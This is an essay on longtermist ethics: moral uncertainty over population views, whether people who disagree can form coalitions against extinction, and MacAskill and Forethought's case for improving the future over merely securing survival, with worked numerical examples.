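Toby Newberry and Toby Ord have developed a third approach, the moral parliament. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. With 100 delegates, a simple vote goes 80 to 20 in favour of helping people alive now. But the total view's delegates care a great deal about extinction, while the person-affecting view's delegates only slightly prefer the alternative. The total view's delegates could offer their 20 votes on another question, such as funding for hospitals, in return for at least 31 votes on this one. The suffering-focused delegates could make a counteroffer.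 The result therefore depends on what else the parliament has to decide, and the delegates for a view with a small credence can't win just by claiming that the stakes are enormous.

The scores also show why it isn't enough to say that many moral views support preventing extinction. It is worthwhile on two of the three views, but ranks first only on the total view. Suppose its person-affecting score rises from +5 to +9. Two views, with a combined credence of 70 per cent, would then rank it first, and it would win under the first rule or in a simple vote, but its expected choiceworthiness would rise only from 187.5 to 189.5.

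Now return to the original scores and suppose that preventing extinction scores −1,000 on the suffering-focused view instead of −50. The person's credences and the ranking on each view stay the same, but preventing extinction now scores

200 + 2.5 − 300 = −97.5,

and helping people alive now wins. In this example, expected choiceworthiness depends on how much is at stake on a single view, and hardly at all on how many views agree. Someone who uses this rule can't settle the matter by counting the moral views that oppose extinction. They need to know how strongly the views that care most about it are for or against.

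### Views that win by scale

On the total view, the stakes grow with the number of future people. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that when enough lives are at stake, maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to favour whatever the total view and similar views recommend, even if we give those views little credence.

The average view, which judges a population by its average wellbeing, illustrates this. Suppose a million people have a wellbeing of 60 each, and we could add another million at 40. The average would fall by 10, while the total would rise by 40 million. If we instead added a billion people at 40, the average would fall by about 20, while the total would rise by 40 billion. The stakes are then twice as high on the average view and a thousand times as high on the total view. So at any fixed conversion rate between their units, the total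 view eventually outweighs the average view as the population grows.

Weighting moral views by credence doesn't always favour survival. Critical-level views are similar to the total view, but on them a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. If that level is 10 and future people have a wellbeing of 6, each life adds 6 on the total view and subtracts 4 on the critical-level view. With equal credence in the two views, each life has an expected value of +1. With 25 per cent credence in the total view and 75 per cent in the critical-level view, each has an expected value of −1.5. Over ten quadrillion lives, this change in credence moves the expected value of survival from +10 quadrillion to −15 quadrillion. The stakes on suffering-focused views can also grow with the population, so a long future may raise them too.

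Mogensen thinks moral uncertainty is a reason for pessimism here. Apart from views such as the average view, plausible theories put the critical level at zero or above, so averaging across them can only raise it from zero. He also argues that, on the most plausible way of setting a positive level, most lives would fall well below it. He knows of no plausible view on which inequality is good in itself, but some people think it is bad. Someone unsure whether it is bad or neutral would therefore count it as somewhat bad, and a long future could contain a great deal of it.

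### Comparing scores

Expected choiceworthiness also requires different views' scores to be on the same scale, and it is unclear what would determine that scale. A person-affecting theorist could multiply all their scores by 1,000 without changing what their view recommends. In the original table, preventing extinction would then score 2,685 and helping people alive now about 4,001, reversing the result. Any multiplier above about 122 would reverse it.

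Sometimes we can compare the stakes on two views by using a case they agree about. If saving a stranger's life is equally good on the total view and the person-affecting view, we can make that the unit for both. The total view then has far more at stake in extinction because it counts far more lives. But someone might think that a person-affecting view makes each existing person matter more, since it leaves out everyone else. The average view also has no obvious life-saving unit, because on that view the value of saving someone depends on how many other people there are.

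MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose adjusting the scores when we have no other way to compare them. We stretch or shrink each view's scores until they have the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. The aim is to give equally credible views an equal say. When there are only two options, every view then gives +1 to the one it favours and −1 to the other. In the original example, preventing extinction scores

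0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.6,

and helping people alive now scores +0.6. The calculation has become a vote weighted by credence. As Mogensen points out, the total view can no longer win such a choice by having more at stake, so Greaves and Ord's result doesn't hold here.

However, adding an option that every view ranks last can change the result of the vote. Suppose such an option, a reckless project, scores 0 on the total view, −100 on the person-affecting view and −500 on the suffering-focused view. It greatly increases the spread of scores on the last two views, so after the adjustment the other two options score nearly the same on each of those views. Preventing extinction, which lost before, now wins with a score of about 0.80, compared with 0.47 for helping people alive now and −1.27 for the reckless project.

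We could avoid this by adjusting scores over a much larger set of options, such as every option the person might ever face. The amount at stake in a particular choice could then differ between views, and the total view might again outweigh the others. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to use only the options available at the time, partly because nobody can list every option in the larger set.

### Uncertainty about how cautious to be

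People can also be uncertain whether Buchak or the standard theory is right about risk. Mogensen suggests that averaging the two would make us somewhat cautious, because some people think we must be cautious on behalf of future generations and he knows of nobody who thinks we must take extra risks on their behalf.

In the example where survival has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, its value is +4 on the standard theory and −0.8 on the cautious rule r(p) = p². Someone who finds the two equally credible should value survival at +1.6 and prefer it to extinction. They would prefer extinction only if their credence in the cautious rule was above five in six.

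Mogensen also gives an argument for ignoring caution if it is permitted but not required. On the standard theory, only maximizing expected value is rational. On the permissive version of Buchak's theory, it is one of many rational choices, so it is rational whichever theory is right. But the argument fails if Buchak's theory requires people to act on their existing attitude to risk. Maximizing expected value would then be irrational on her theory for someone cautious by temperament, even though the standard theory requires it.

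## Positive and negative longtermism: which goals can people share?

The delegates in a moral parliament are imagined by one person, but real people who disagree about what is good can refuse to work together, leave early or cheat. A goal that most of them can accept therefore has a practical advantage, whichever of their moral views is right.

### Two kinds of longtermist

In an EA Forum post, quinn distinguishes negative from positive longtermism. Suppose humanity escapes extinction, along with any lesser disaster that would undo its past revolutions, but nothing ever gets better for the poor, for animals or for astronauts. Negative longtermists would call this a win, while positive longtermists would call it a loss. At the extreme, positive longtermists would think that failing to end suffering, or to bring prosperity to a vast number of planets, is as bad as extinction.

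quinn says that he has pushed both poles further than anyone probably holds them. He sees the typical longtermist, and the longtermism of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, as a kind of average of the two. His guess is that Ord would tell us to lean at least 75 per cent towards the positive pole, though he isn't sure Ord would accept the distinction at all.

Rockwell noticed the same difference in how people think about existential risk. Some treat its two parts, extinction and the loss of humanity's potential, as a single concern and others keep them apart, so Rockwell often saw them talking past each other. One suggestion on Rockwell's page was to use "positive longtermism" for anything to do with reaching full potential and "negative longtermism" for "mere extinction protection". Those definitions classify disempowerment oddly, because someone who fights a permanent dictatorship only because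 dictatorship is dreadful, with no ideal future in mind, would count as a positive longtermist.

quinn's reason for preferring the negative pole is that positive goals bring in everybody's political tastes. A philosophy professor wants a long reflection, an engineer wants more space travel, a conservative wants a return to rural life, and a liberal wants to average the world's cultures. All four can agree not to kill everyone. quinn himself opposes the long reflection, because he thinks humanity would have to lose far too much of its diversity before it could hold one. So even a proposal to postpone the choice between futures has opponents.

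He thinks elements of positive longtermism are crucial if things are to improve for the poor, the animals and the astronauts. He also thinks positive longtermism may be better at finding common ground between people who want to prevent extinction and people who want to reduce suffering. But he concludes that negative longtermism is better for forming projects and teams, and he would be very upset if positive longtermists became the public face of the movement. He would change his mind if a fifth of the world's defence spending went towards preventing extinction and comparable disasters. In that case, he thinks the effective altruism movement should turn to positive goals, because it is small by comparison.

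A goal is easier to share when it rules out very few of the futures that people want. Negative wording alone isn't enough. "Don't kill everyone" and "stop eating animals" are both negative, but hardly anyone wants a future without people, while many want one in which they can eat meat. In another post, quinn puts veganism at 6 per cent, compared with 37 per cent of Americans who want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases.

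Nearly everyone may be able to agree on avoiding more than extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, the independent researcher Michael St Jules expected people to converge on the view that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when doing so takes few enough resources. He thought they would probably keep disagreeing about population ethics, about whether nature or ethnic groups matter in themselves, and about how to treat risk. Greg Colbourn, another participant, added that people will want utopias that resemble their religion's heaven or an idealised version of their country.

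### Is there a downside?

On 19 March 2025, in Tremlett's thread, quinn gave another reason to favour negative longtermism. He felt more comfortable leaving positive longtermism to wiser successors, and thought it carried too great a risk of locking in today's values. He saw negative longtermism as a clear-cut responsibility with "no real downside", except in contrived examples where we sacrifice people alive now for future lives.

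niplav had written something similar two days earlier. He thought that if we take moral progress seriously and try to avoid lock-in, most work on improving the future turns into something close to preventing extinction. If we don't, it may just lock in what we happen to value now. Tremlett gave an example when Maxime Riché asked whether we could influence the future through the goals of superintelligent AI. He knew of no uncontroversial value to give such a system that wasn't already part of basic attempts to control it, which he would support mainly to prevent extinction. Riché had suggested giving it the goal of working out which goals to pursue. But quinn's objection to the long reflection shows that some people would resist even that.

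Several people in the thread did see a downside. John Salter, who expected the far future to be bad on average, wouldn't work to cause extinction, because that would be hard to do without lying or killing. St Jules replied that Salter could still try to persuade others that preventing extinction does harm. Someone who did this would be opposing quinn's project openly but peacefully. bn__ doubted that keeping options open is enough, because people may never consider the better futures unless somebody is already thinking about how to bring them about.

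quinn also doubts that negative longtermists can ever finish their work. Ord hopes for "existential security", a state in which the danger has passed for good. quinn calls this a delusion, because he expects the intelligence a person needs to destroy the world to keep falling as technology improves. He suggests that each generation should protect the next one to three and train some of their members to do the same. He compares this to proof by induction, in which a mathematician shows that something is true of zero, and that if it is true of any number it is also true of the next.

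Unlike a proof, each step here can fail. There are about 15 generations between now and the 25th century. If each has a 99 per cent chance of getting its successors through safely, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^15 ≈ 0.86.

At 90 per cent each, it falls to 0.21. quinn admits that changing values make the plan hard to rely on, but thinks it is a much better bet than looking for something we can do today to protect a distant century. His plan requires people to share the goal over time as well as across the political spectrum, and later generations may care less about it than we do.

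People who share the goal of avoiding extinction may still disagree about how to achieve it. quinn suspects that economic growth makes destruction easier, and asks whether people worried about extinction should therefore join the movement against growth. A finance minister in a poor country who is just as worried about extinction would presumably not join.

### How much the far future should govern

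Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two forms of longtermism by how much the far future should guide decisions, rather than by what longtermists aim at. According to minimal longtermism, it is extremely important for the sake of the far future that philanthropists, talented individuals choosing a career, and some policymakers direct far more resources towards the existential risks that advanced technology creates. This could be true even if there were no other good way to improve the far future, if the far future had no bearing on most decisions, and if the work needed less than 2 per cent of world GDP.

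Expansive longtermism goes further in all three respects. It holds that a very wide variety of projects would greatly improve the far future, and that effects on the far future mainly determine which option is better in nearly every decision that nearly anyone faces. It also holds that this will probably remain true for decades, even if people spend more than half of world GDP with the far future in mind. Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but find the arguments for it much more speculative.

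Positive and negative longtermism, in quinn's sense, could each be modest or demanding. For example, a negative longtermist might want the world to spend half its income on vaccines, bunkers and asteroid defences, while a positive longtermist might want only a treaty on how to divide up other planets.

How demanding a goal is affects who will support it. Most people don't think the far future bears on what to have for breakfast, and minimal longtermism is compatible with that view. Greaves and Tarsney note that if longtermism implied spending 80 per cent of world GDP on the far future, at massive expense to people alive now, some would take this as proof that the reasoning had gone wrong. So people who all want to prevent extinction may disagree about how much to spend on it. quinn's condition for changing his mind, a fifth of defence spending, is fairly cheap by comparison. If the world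 spends 2.5 per cent of its output on defence, that would be half of one per cent of output.

Some work fits both sides of quinn's distinction between positive and negative longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney list some indirect ways to reduce the dangers of technology. Better education might produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Better forecasting could give earlier warning of a threat, and better moral values might make people act against it more vigorously. A positive longtermist could support all of these for their own reasons. But improving people's values requires deciding which values are better, and quinn hopes to avoid that argument.

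The largest coalition might include people who never think about the far future. Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) points out that a pandemic or nuclear war in 10 or 30 years might kill you and everyone you know. Alexander thinks longtermists rarely reach conclusions that a thoughtful person with shorter horizons would reject, and that the exceptions rarely matter in practice. Possible exceptions include gradually changing a civilisation's values and funding a project that raises economic growth by 0.01 per cent a year, which would make the world only 0.3 per cent richer than otherwise after 30 years but 2.7 times as rich after 10,000 years.

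### Alice, Bob and Adam

quinn imagines that Alice and Bob want different futures but have a common enemy, Adam. If they don't defeat him, both will be stuck with a future they consider terrible. They could form what quinn calls a "myopic coalition", which sets aside their differences until Adam has lost. Adam could be a tyrant or a rogue AI, or he could stand for the risk of extinction.

Alice may be tempted to let Bob fight Adam while she prepares for the later contest with Bob. To see when she would, suppose Adam loses 80 per cent of the time if they both fight him, 50 per cent if only one does, and 20 per cent if neither does. Alice values her own future at 10, Bob's at 2 and Adam's at −10. If Adam loses after both or neither fought him, Alice and Bob are equally likely to get their way. If he loses after only one fought him, the other has saved their strength and gets their way 90 per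 cent of the time.

If they both work, the outcome is worth

0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.8

to Alice. If she holds back while Bob works, it is worth

0.5 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.4.

She does better by working. Now suppose she values Bob's future at −8, almost as bad as Adam's. Working alongside Bob is then worth −1.2 to her and holding back is worth −0.9, so she holds back. The table shows what each combination is worth to Alice.

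| Who works against Adam | Bob's future is worth 2 to Alice | Bob's future is worth −8 to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| Only Bob | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Only Alice | −3.6 | −8.1 |
| Neither | −6.8 | −7.8 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by working in the middle column's case and by holding back in the right-hand column's. If Bob feels the same way about her future in the second case, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hold back and end up at −7.8 although both would prefer the −1.2 they could get by working together.

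Alice can dislike Bob's future a good deal and still cooperate with him, since the break-even value is about −7.1. This supports quinn's case for coalitions against extinction. People who disagree bitterly about politics can work together as long as each thinks the other's victory would be clearly better than extinction.

But liking Bob's future isn't always enough. quinn says that when the two futures are very different, both sides must believe that defeating Adam depends entirely on their working together. In the example, a weaker belief is enough. With Bob's future worth 2 to her, Alice holds back if she thinks Bob has more than a two-thirds chance of beating Adam alone. This is a danger for a goal as popular as preventing extinction, because each supporter can expect the others to succeed without them.

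quinn allows an exception where both sides can credibly promise not to get a head start on the next contest. In the example, such a promise doesn't have to be watertight. Even when Bob's future is worth −8 to Alice, she will work with him if holding back would give her less than about an 87 per cent chance of winning afterwards, instead of 90.

Without trust, a coalition may never form. quinn mentions anti-authoritarian leftists arguing online about whether to join authoritarian ones against capitalism. The anti-authoritarians could use the help, but they remember what happened to people like them when their former allies took power. He also gives a silly example in which ice cream lovers and pizza lovers rise up against broccoli. They might build trust beforehand by eating some of each other's food, but they might still go to war with each other after winning.

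A bargain also has to give something to both sides. quinn once suggested a "moral handshake" in which meat-eaters would please vegans concerned about animal suffering by eating beef instead of chicken. Someone replied that the meat-eaters get nothing out of this, except perhaps in a couple where one partner is vegan. quinn conceded that an agreement that relies on friendship isn't much of a handshake. Preventing extinction benefits anyone who wants to go on living. It may not appeal to people who mainly fear vast suffering, because they see a longer future as part of the danger. They would need something in return, such as help making the worst futures less likely.

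In notes from February 2023, quinn sketched an institution that would "unite on pessimism" and fund work on the dangers of software. It would exclude only optimists who think everything is fine. Opinion polls about how much people value future lives would help decide how much money went to preventing extinction, and forecasters would judge how likely each threat was. If Alice and Bob feared different dangers, researchers would look for work that reduced both, and would watch for work that worsened a danger a third person feared. quinn ruled out adding up expected losses, because there is no common unit for Alice's fear of losing everything she loves and Bob's fear of losing 60 per cent of what he loves. He thought the institution couldn't possibly exist in real life, but that achieving even one of its aims would be a big win.

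Alice and Bob could also bargain over what happens after Adam's defeat. David Manheim argued in Tremlett's symposium that people could create a lot of value by negotiating a future that is good for all of them, even if their values never converge. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, was less hopeful about his own share, because he mostly wants stars, which are a rival good. But he thought he could perhaps pay the owners of digital minds to make those minds happy, which might cost the owners little. Devin Kalish, writing in the debate thread, expected conflicts of values to become easier to resolve the longer we survive, because there will be more to share.

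### What the public thinks

Two users in Tremlett's thread made opposite guesses about how much the public cares whether humanity continues. alene wrote that most people have a strong drive to perpetuate humanity. In Tax Geek's experience, most people care about themselves, their children and perhaps their grandchildren, but have only weak preferences about whether humanity as a whole continues.

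*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found some support for both. Its 2,507 participants were British students and members of the British and American public. They thought humanity needs to prevent its own extinction, but most did not share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad. In a version of his comparison, participants considered a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the one that kills 80 per cent.

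The researchers then changed the question for other groups. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, just under half thought the final step was the worst. The proportion also rose when the researchers specified that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and last for a very long time, and it reached about three-quarters when they added that this long future would be far better than life today. Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and overlook the long-term consequences.

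These results suggest wide support for preventing extinction, though mostly not out of concern for extinction as such. People concerned about the deaths will be nearly as keen to prevent a disaster that kills 80 per cent of humanity. They make good allies against pandemics and nuclear war, where the same precautions help prevent both extinction and smaller disasters. They have less reason to support a project that would only help humanity recover afterwards, such as a remote refuge for a few thousand people.

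The last result is awkward for quinn, because a vision of a wonderful future led most participants to see extinction as uniquely bad. Positive longtermism may therefore be a good way to recruit people to a negative goal. But the question described that future only in broad terms, as one free of problems such as war and crime. A detailed utopia, with particular laws and customs, might well have appealed to far fewer people.

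*Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on the underlying moral views, with 5,776 people. Participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. This fits niplav's claim that people care more about downsides than upsides, at least when the downside is suffering. But participants also thought it was good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they did not share the view that creating a happy person is morally neutral. Someone who agrees with them has a reason to regret extinction apart from the deaths, as long as enough future people would be happy.

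Participants also cared about average as well as total welfare. Strangely, they even preferred adding suffering people to a more miserable world if this raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they leaned more towards the population with the better total. Because their answers changed after brief reflection, they are weak evidence of what people would support after a long public debate.

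Will MacAskill looked for evidence of public support in what governments pay to save lives. In Tremlett's symposium, he said the US government values each life saved in expectation at around $10 million. A 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million people in the United States would save about 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at that rate. MacAskill put the value at over $1 trillion. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but thought such sums showed how much hidden demand there is for preventing disaster.

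Others doubted the figure. Christopher Clay thought it reflected a government's wish to avoid blame, since far more is spent to save a life in air transport than through disease prevention. Tremlett pointed out that officials designed the figure for much smaller choices, and that the government would pay far more to rescue a few hostages. The arithmetic supports Tremlett, because the same method would value lowering the risk by one percentage point at $34 trillion, which is more than anyone could pay and roughly everything the country produces in a year.

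Support for a broad aim may also not carry over to particular projects. David Moss suggested that "reducing risk of extinction" may appeal to people more than "longtermist trajectory change" (altering the long-run course of civilisation), while a concrete aim such as promoting democracy might be more popular than reducing the risk from AI, though his team's initial research did not suggest this was so. If it were, quinn's advice on forming teams would hold for broad aims but could fail for the specific projects people join.

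### Working on goals that others don't share

Parker Whitfill worried that a longtermist who seeks out neglected goals might be "defecting" against people with other values, which is a problem like Alice's. Suppose two groups have ten units of effort each. A unit spent on a goal they share is worth 1 to both groups. A unit spent on a contested goal is worth 1.5 to the group that spends it and −1.5 to the other. Each group gains by switching to its contested goal, whatever the other does. But if both switch, their efforts cancel out and each ends up with nothing, instead of the 20 each would get if both stuck to the shared goal.

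Ozzie Gooen's worry that groups would fight over shares of the universe fits this case. Tyler John went further and called attempts to change the long-term future "longterm power grabs" by people with a certain set of values, a description he acknowledged was cynical. He thought this was partly a point in their favour, because many powerful people compete for control today but very few care who controls the distant future. A plan that moves power only later may therefore meet little resistance. But some people would still lose by it, even if they don't notice in time to object.

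Opposing a power grab is a negative goal, but it can divide people in a way that preventing extinction does not. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift among longtermists from preventing an AI takeover to preventing extreme concentration of power in human hands. One reason it gives is that getting AI to do what people intend now looks more manageable than some had expected. Human rulers usually have a use for other humans, so a coalition concerned only with extinction might not resist them. Some of its members might also hope to rule.

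Some neglected goals have no opponents. MacAskill mentioned making sure that people put resources outside the solar system to their best use, which hardly anyone thinks about. If one group values such a goal and the other is indifferent to it, a unit spent on it might be worth 1.5 to the first group and nothing to the second. Each group still gains by switching to its own goal, but if both switch, each ends up with 15 instead of the 20 it would have had if both had worked on the shared goal, even though neither has worked against the other.

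The user OscarD asked MacAskill whether wide support for preventing extinction matters more because it makes progress easier or because it makes extra help less necessary. MacAskill thought the second effect was stronger. He expected society to mobilise against dangers such as engineered pandemics as they became more obvious, but not to put massive resources into how people use distant stars. He acknowledged that some people expect the dangers to take the world almost completely by surprise.

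In the example with two groups, MacAskill would be right if a further unit on the shared goal were worth less than 0.75 to each group. If other people already do most of the work on that goal, a further unit might be worth only 0.7. Each group would then get 14 from sticking to the shared goal and 15 from pursuing separate goals that nobody opposes.

If ten groups share a goal, a unit spent on it benefits all ten. This does more good than spending the unit on something worth 1.5 to a single group, until the benefit to each of the ten falls below 0.15. Wide support can therefore be a reason to keep contributing for longer, unless the other supporters have already done the work. The condition quinn sets for turning to positive goals depends on how much governments spend on preventing extinction, and people can approve of that goal while leaving others to pay for it.

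## The case for improving the future instead

People who agree that humanity should survive can still disagree about how to spend the next million pounds. Some longtermists think that making a surviving civilisation better would do at least as much good as making survival more likely. They argue against a rule that Nick Bostrom proposed.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is about what is lost when technology develops late. A civilisation that settles space later has less time to fill it with good lives, so the total view gives a reason to speed up progress, but it gives a much stronger reason to prevent extinction. Suppose the resources of space could support good lives for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that value, while extinction would waste all of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would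 be worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that, for utilitarians who hold the total view and go by expected value, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

He later extended this advice to anyone acting out of impersonal concern. Under Maxipok, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A dull but decent future and a magnificent one both count as OK, so someone who follows the rule makes no effort to turn the first into the second.

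### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers:

V = S × F.

S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without locking itself into a future of almost no value. Extinction would lock in such a future, and so would a takeover by AI with worthless goals. F is the average value of the future if humanity gets through, as a fraction of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

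Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, so that V is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise V to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as making survival certain.

For the chance of survival, MacAskill's post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites a 4 per cent chance of extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1 per cent from a survey of people with excellent forecasting records, and Toby Ord's 16 per cent for all existential catastrophes this century. Ord's figure would raise the ratio from 36 to 47. The 10 per cent for flourishing is not based on a survey, but MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a figure of about that size in two further essays, arguing that a flourishing future is a narrow target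 and that people are unlikely to home in on it.

The ratio can be written as

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S),

which is 1 whenever S and F are equal. In the table, the first three rows use figures from MacAskill and from Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), and the others show what different assumptions would do.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
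| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. In Tremlett's thread, Greg Colbourn suspected that many who voted for improving the future would switch if they shared his belief that extinction within five years is more likely than not. But if S is 50 per cent and F is still 10 per cent, the ratio is 9, so those voters would need another reason to switch, such as thinking that extinction is easier to prevent.

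The last row matters more for moral disagreement. F depends on what we value as well as on what we expect to happen. Someone who thinks a peaceful, free and happy Earth would be nearly as good as possible might put F at 90 per cent, and would see more than twice as much at stake in survival as in improving the future. MacAskill writes that moving from 50 to 60 per cent of the best future is as important as moving from 0 to 10. That follows from how he defines the units, so it doesn't show that a person who cares most about reaching a decent future is mistaken.

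Forethought adds that survival may be worth less than the simple multiplication suggests. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F still averages 10 per cent and the risk still averages 20 per cent. But 95 per cent of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the futures we would save by preventing them are worth on average only 1.9 per cent as much as the best future. Making survival certain would then add 0.0038 instead of 0.02, and the ratio would rise from 36 to about 185.

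There may be a correlation in the other direction too. If very capable AI takes less computing power than we think, a dangerous AI could arrive suddenly, but the same computing power could also support more value later. The worlds most in need of saving would then also have more potential value. Forethought thinks this is the weaker consideration but calls the matter debatable.

### When a lower risk is a worse bet

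In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought separates two ways in which an action can improve the future. Call the action x, and compare it with a baseline b, which is to waste the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do x, and Kx is the average value of the future if we do x and avoid catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the gain from x is

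(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the "existential impact", the change in our chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what a surviving future would have been worth anyway. The second is the "trajectory impact", the change in what a surviving future is worth multiplied by our new chance of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who follows Maxipok tries to maximise the first term and ignores the second.

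Forethought's example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten control over citizens, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time. If a surviving future without this government is worth 100, the gain from creating it is

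(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The expected value falls from 99 to 95, yet Maxipok favours the government.

Giving extra weight to downsides doesn't justify the rule, because a permanent loss of freedom is also a downside. Caution about risk could justify it, but only if the caution were extreme. With r(p) = p², going without the government is worth about 98 and having it is worth 95. A cautious person would prefer the government only if the exponent exceeded 5.1, which is far more caution than Lara Buchak considers reasonable.

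A defender of Maxipok can object that the example assumes knowledge nobody could have. If the government might turn out to protect diversity, or might collapse after a century, the true figure could be very different from 5 per cent. The example shows that following Maxipok can be a mistake, but not that it often is.

### Near-worthless or near-best

Bostrom had already written that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Forethought calls a strict version of this condition "Dichotomy". It is the claim that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can move a future out of these two clusters.

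Suppose every possible future is worth either between 0 and 1 or between 99 and 100. Improving a future within its range gains at most 1, while moving it from the low range to the high one gains at least 98. As long as we can affect the chance of catastrophe, we would lose almost nothing by following Maxipok.

Bostrom suggested that futures would cluster like this because many civilisations, once good enough, would gradually approach the best course. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible will go on to achieve 90 per cent.

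Greater wealth might lead people to spend a larger share of it on doing good. Suppose a person gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending £x on themselves, and one unit from each pound they spend on doing good. After the first £100, each further pound gives them more satisfaction if spent on doing good. With £1,000 they would spend 90 per cent on doing good, and with £1 million they would spend 99.99 per cent. If our descendants are enormously rich, they could spend nearly everything they have on doing good, even if their wish to do so is weak.

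Forethought replies that some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might devote vast resources to mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to their god. And people who expected a moral argument to change their minds could commit their resources in advance, so that the argument wouldn't affect how those resources were used.

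A ceiling on value could also produce two clusters, but only if it were low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it and high enough that ours hasn't already. If ours had, a long future could add little value. Forethought doubts that badness has a matching limit, so bad futures could still vary widely.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be far better than nearly all others. Forethought uses the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as the other things people are likely to make, any future without it is close to worthless by comparison.

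Even if most possible uses of resources would create little value, the likely uses may not. Almost every possible arrangement of matter fails to be a working car, but General Motors still produces cars. The relevant comparison is between valorium and what people will probably choose to make, and there is little evidence on whether valorium would be a thousand times better. Some of it suggests that experiences differ greatly in intensity. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too.

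Forethought also asks readers to choose between two decades. In one, every moment is as good as the best experiences of their life. The other begins with three days of the best experience possible for any being, and the rest is neutral. Few people would clearly prefer the second, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience. There is no reason to expect evolution to have made human joy as intense as joy can be, so Forethought remains agnostic.

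Even if valorium is that much better, different groups may divide up the future. Suppose one group controls 30 per cent of space and uses it perfectly, while everyone else produces nothing of value. The future is then worth 30 per cent of the best possible future, which lies between the two clusters. If survival is already nearly certain, raising that group's share by one percentage point would add about 1 per cent of the best future's value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add only 0.3 per cent. The other groups may not agree that they produce nothing of value, however, and would have reason to resist.

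Uncertainty also tends to put some futures between the clusters, as it does for someone who gives equal credence to Dichotomy and to a view on which the value of futures varies smoothly. A defender could reply that far more is at stake if valorium exists, so we should act as if it does. Forethought thinks this reasoning lets ever more extreme views dominate. Suppose we give 1 per cent credence to the view that the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, and 0.1 per cent to the view that it is 100,000 times better. The first adds 10 to the expected multiple and the second adds 100. A still more extreme view could add even more, and there is no obvious place to stop.

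### Making improvements last

All this assumes that smaller improvements would last. If dictatorships, wars and changes in values all eventually fade, but extinction is permanent, it might still be best to focus on survival.

Forethought points out that this would support a narrower rule than Maxipok. Under that rule, we would try to preserve the civilisation that humans began, whatever happened to humans. An AI that killed everyone might continue that civilisation, so work to make AI share human aims would no longer come first, although Ord's *The Precipice* gives that work the highest priority among efforts to reduce existential risk.

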